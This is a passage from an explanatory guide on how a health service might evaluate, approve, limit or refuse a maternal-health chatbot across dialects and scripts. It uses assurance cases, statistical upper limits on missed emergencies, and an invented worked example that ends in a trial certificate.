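| Approve for named tasks | The chatbot does the listed tasks on its own | The upper limits are low enough, on questions that resemble patients' own |
| Approve with human review | A qualified speaker checks every reply before it goes out | The drafts save time, and the reviewers have time to read them properly |
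| Approve a time-limited trial | A small group uses the chatbot until a fixed date | Test results are good but say too little about real use, and staff can monitor it |
| Refuse | No use for that task, dialect or script | The failure rate is too high, or nobody can measure or monitor it |

### The case for refusing, and its cost

A health service can later approve a chatbot it wrongly refused, but the harm may be irreversible if a chatbot it approved tells a woman with a haemorrhage to rest. Waiting for a bigger test may not help with the rarest harms. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 prompts without a harmful response can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the rate of harm considered unacceptable is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

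Approval can also create risks. Patients may trust a chatbot that carries the health service's name and call the midwife less often. Suppliers have little reason to pay for tests in a small language if buyers don't require them. The language would then remain without benchmarks, and its speakers would keep facing risks that English speakers do not. Refusing approval gives the supplier a commercial reason to help produce the evidence.

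These are good reasons to refuse when a mistake could kill and nobody is available to monitor the chatbot. But refusals mostly hurt speakers of small languages. Someone has to read about 3,000 conversations to find a one-in-1,000 fault, whether the language has two million speakers or 200 million. Two midwives can't hire people to do that the way a large health system can. If every language has to meet the same standard of proof without outside help, small ones will be refused more often even where the chatbot works equally well.

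Some patients would otherwise use a general-purpose chatbot, so the health service should compare its own chatbot with what women use now, and measure how well that alternative performs where it can. If a product only had to be better than nothing, almost any product could be justified.

A refusal should therefore be as narrow as the evidence allows. It should state what evidence is missing, who will collect and pay for it, and when the health service will reconsider.

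### From evidence to a claim

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long used them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build them for AI from claims, arguments and evidence.

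For the maternal-health chatbot, a claim might be that it recognises emergencies in one dialect well enough for a supervised trial. The evidence would include the chatbot's answers to the midwives' questions, and the argument would explain why those results apply to real patients. Writing out that argument exposes its main weakness, which is that midwives wrote the questions and patients may describe the same symptoms differently. A small trial in which midwives read the conversations could address this.

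*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI that acts in the physical world, warns against pooling evidence without considering whether it shares a source of error. If one judge graded the answers to both the translated questions and the midwives' own, good results on both might reflect a single mistake by the judge.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues envisage that government bodies or accredited third parties would check assurance cases and a registry would keep the approved versions. A small health service could ask a clinician from outside the project to look for gaps in the argument. The certificate can then be a short public summary of the assurance case.

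### A decision on the maternal-health chatbot

All the results and limits in this example are invented. The contract allows the chatbot to miss at most 3% of emergencies. The midwives' 60 emergency questions are too few to show that it complies, because even a perfect score leaves an upper limit of about 5% on the miss rate. They would need about 100 questions if the chatbot missed none, or 160 if it missed one.

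The midwives therefore write another 100 questions, each describing a different situation. They ask the chatbot all 160 three times in each dialect and script. They grade the answers themselves and count a question as missed if any of the three answers fails to tell the woman to get care.

| Dialect and script | Emergencies missed | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| First dialect, traditional script | 0 of 160 | 1.9% |
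| First dialect, Latin letters | 1 of 160 | 2.9% |
| Second dialect, traditional script | 3 of 160 | 4.8% |
| Second dialect, Latin letters | 8 of 160 | 8.9% |

The chatbot meets the limit in the first dialect. In the second, it missed 5% of emergencies described in Latin letters, which is how most patients type. Its true miss rate in the traditional script could well be above 3%, although the measured rate of 1.9% looks acceptable. A single average over all four rows would also have been 1.9%, hiding the problem.

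A chatbot could catch every emergency by treating every message as one, so the midwives also check for false alarms. In the first dialect, the chatbot being tested raises 22 false alarms in 240 routine questions. The upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 13%, which is within the 15% the contract allows. But about 4.7% of its routine answers contain unsafe advice, which is far too many to send without review.

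The health service makes four decisions:

- **Emergency messages in the first dialect:** It approves a three-month trial with 100 women. When the chatbot detects a danger sign, it sends the approved message on its own and alerts a midwife. Midwives also read the messages it did not flag.
- **Routine questions in the first dialect:** The chatbot drafts replies, and a midwife approves each one before it goes out.
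- **The second dialect:** It refuses any use of the chatbot. Women who write in this dialect immediately get a fixed message with the emergency number, and a midwife answers them.
- **Doses of medicines:** It refuses this task in both dialects, because nobody has tested it.

If the 100 women have 1,000 conversations during the trial, the midwives have about a 63% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000. A trial that finds no faults would justify a larger one, as in any staged release, but would not justify ending monitoring.

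The certificate for the trial could read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Language | First dialect only, in the traditional script and Latin letters, including words from the national language |
| Tasks | Sends the approved emergency message; drafts replies to routine questions for a midwife to approve |
| Version | The exact model, instructions, filters and medical content that the midwives tested |
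| Evidence | Missed 0 of 160 emergencies in the traditional script (upper limit 1.9%) and 1 of 160 in Latin letters (upper limit 2.9%); midwives wrote the questions and graded the answers |
| Untested harms | Medicine doses, signs of violence at home, thoughts of suicide, voice messages, and deliberate attempts to obtain dangerous advice |
| Expiry | Three months after the first patient signs up |
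| Triggers for retesting | A change to any part of the tested version, a new clinical protocol, a new task, a missed emergency, or patients raising topics that the test did not cover |

Readers can recalculate the limits from the counts, but developers rarely publish such counts. In a preliminary review of nine developer publications, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials.

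Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that an outside company may update a model and the system owner may have no control over the change, so the certificate is useful only if the supplier can identify the version in use.

### The same results at lower stakes

Suppose the chatbot only told patients when clinics open and how to book an appointment. A wrong answer would usually mean a wasted journey, so the health service might accept an error rate of 10%. Eight errors in 160 questions, with an upper limit of 8.9% on the error rate, would be good enough, even in the second dialect and in Latin letters. Thirty questions answered without error in each dialect and script would also be enough. The midwives could write and grade them in a day or so, and the health service could approve the chatbot for a year, with a telephone number for reporting mistakes.

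Some women would still tell an appointments chatbot that they were bleeding. The health service could test how well the chatbot recognised such messages, but that would again take at least 100 emergency questions for each dialect and script. Putting the emergency number at the top of every reply would be simpler.
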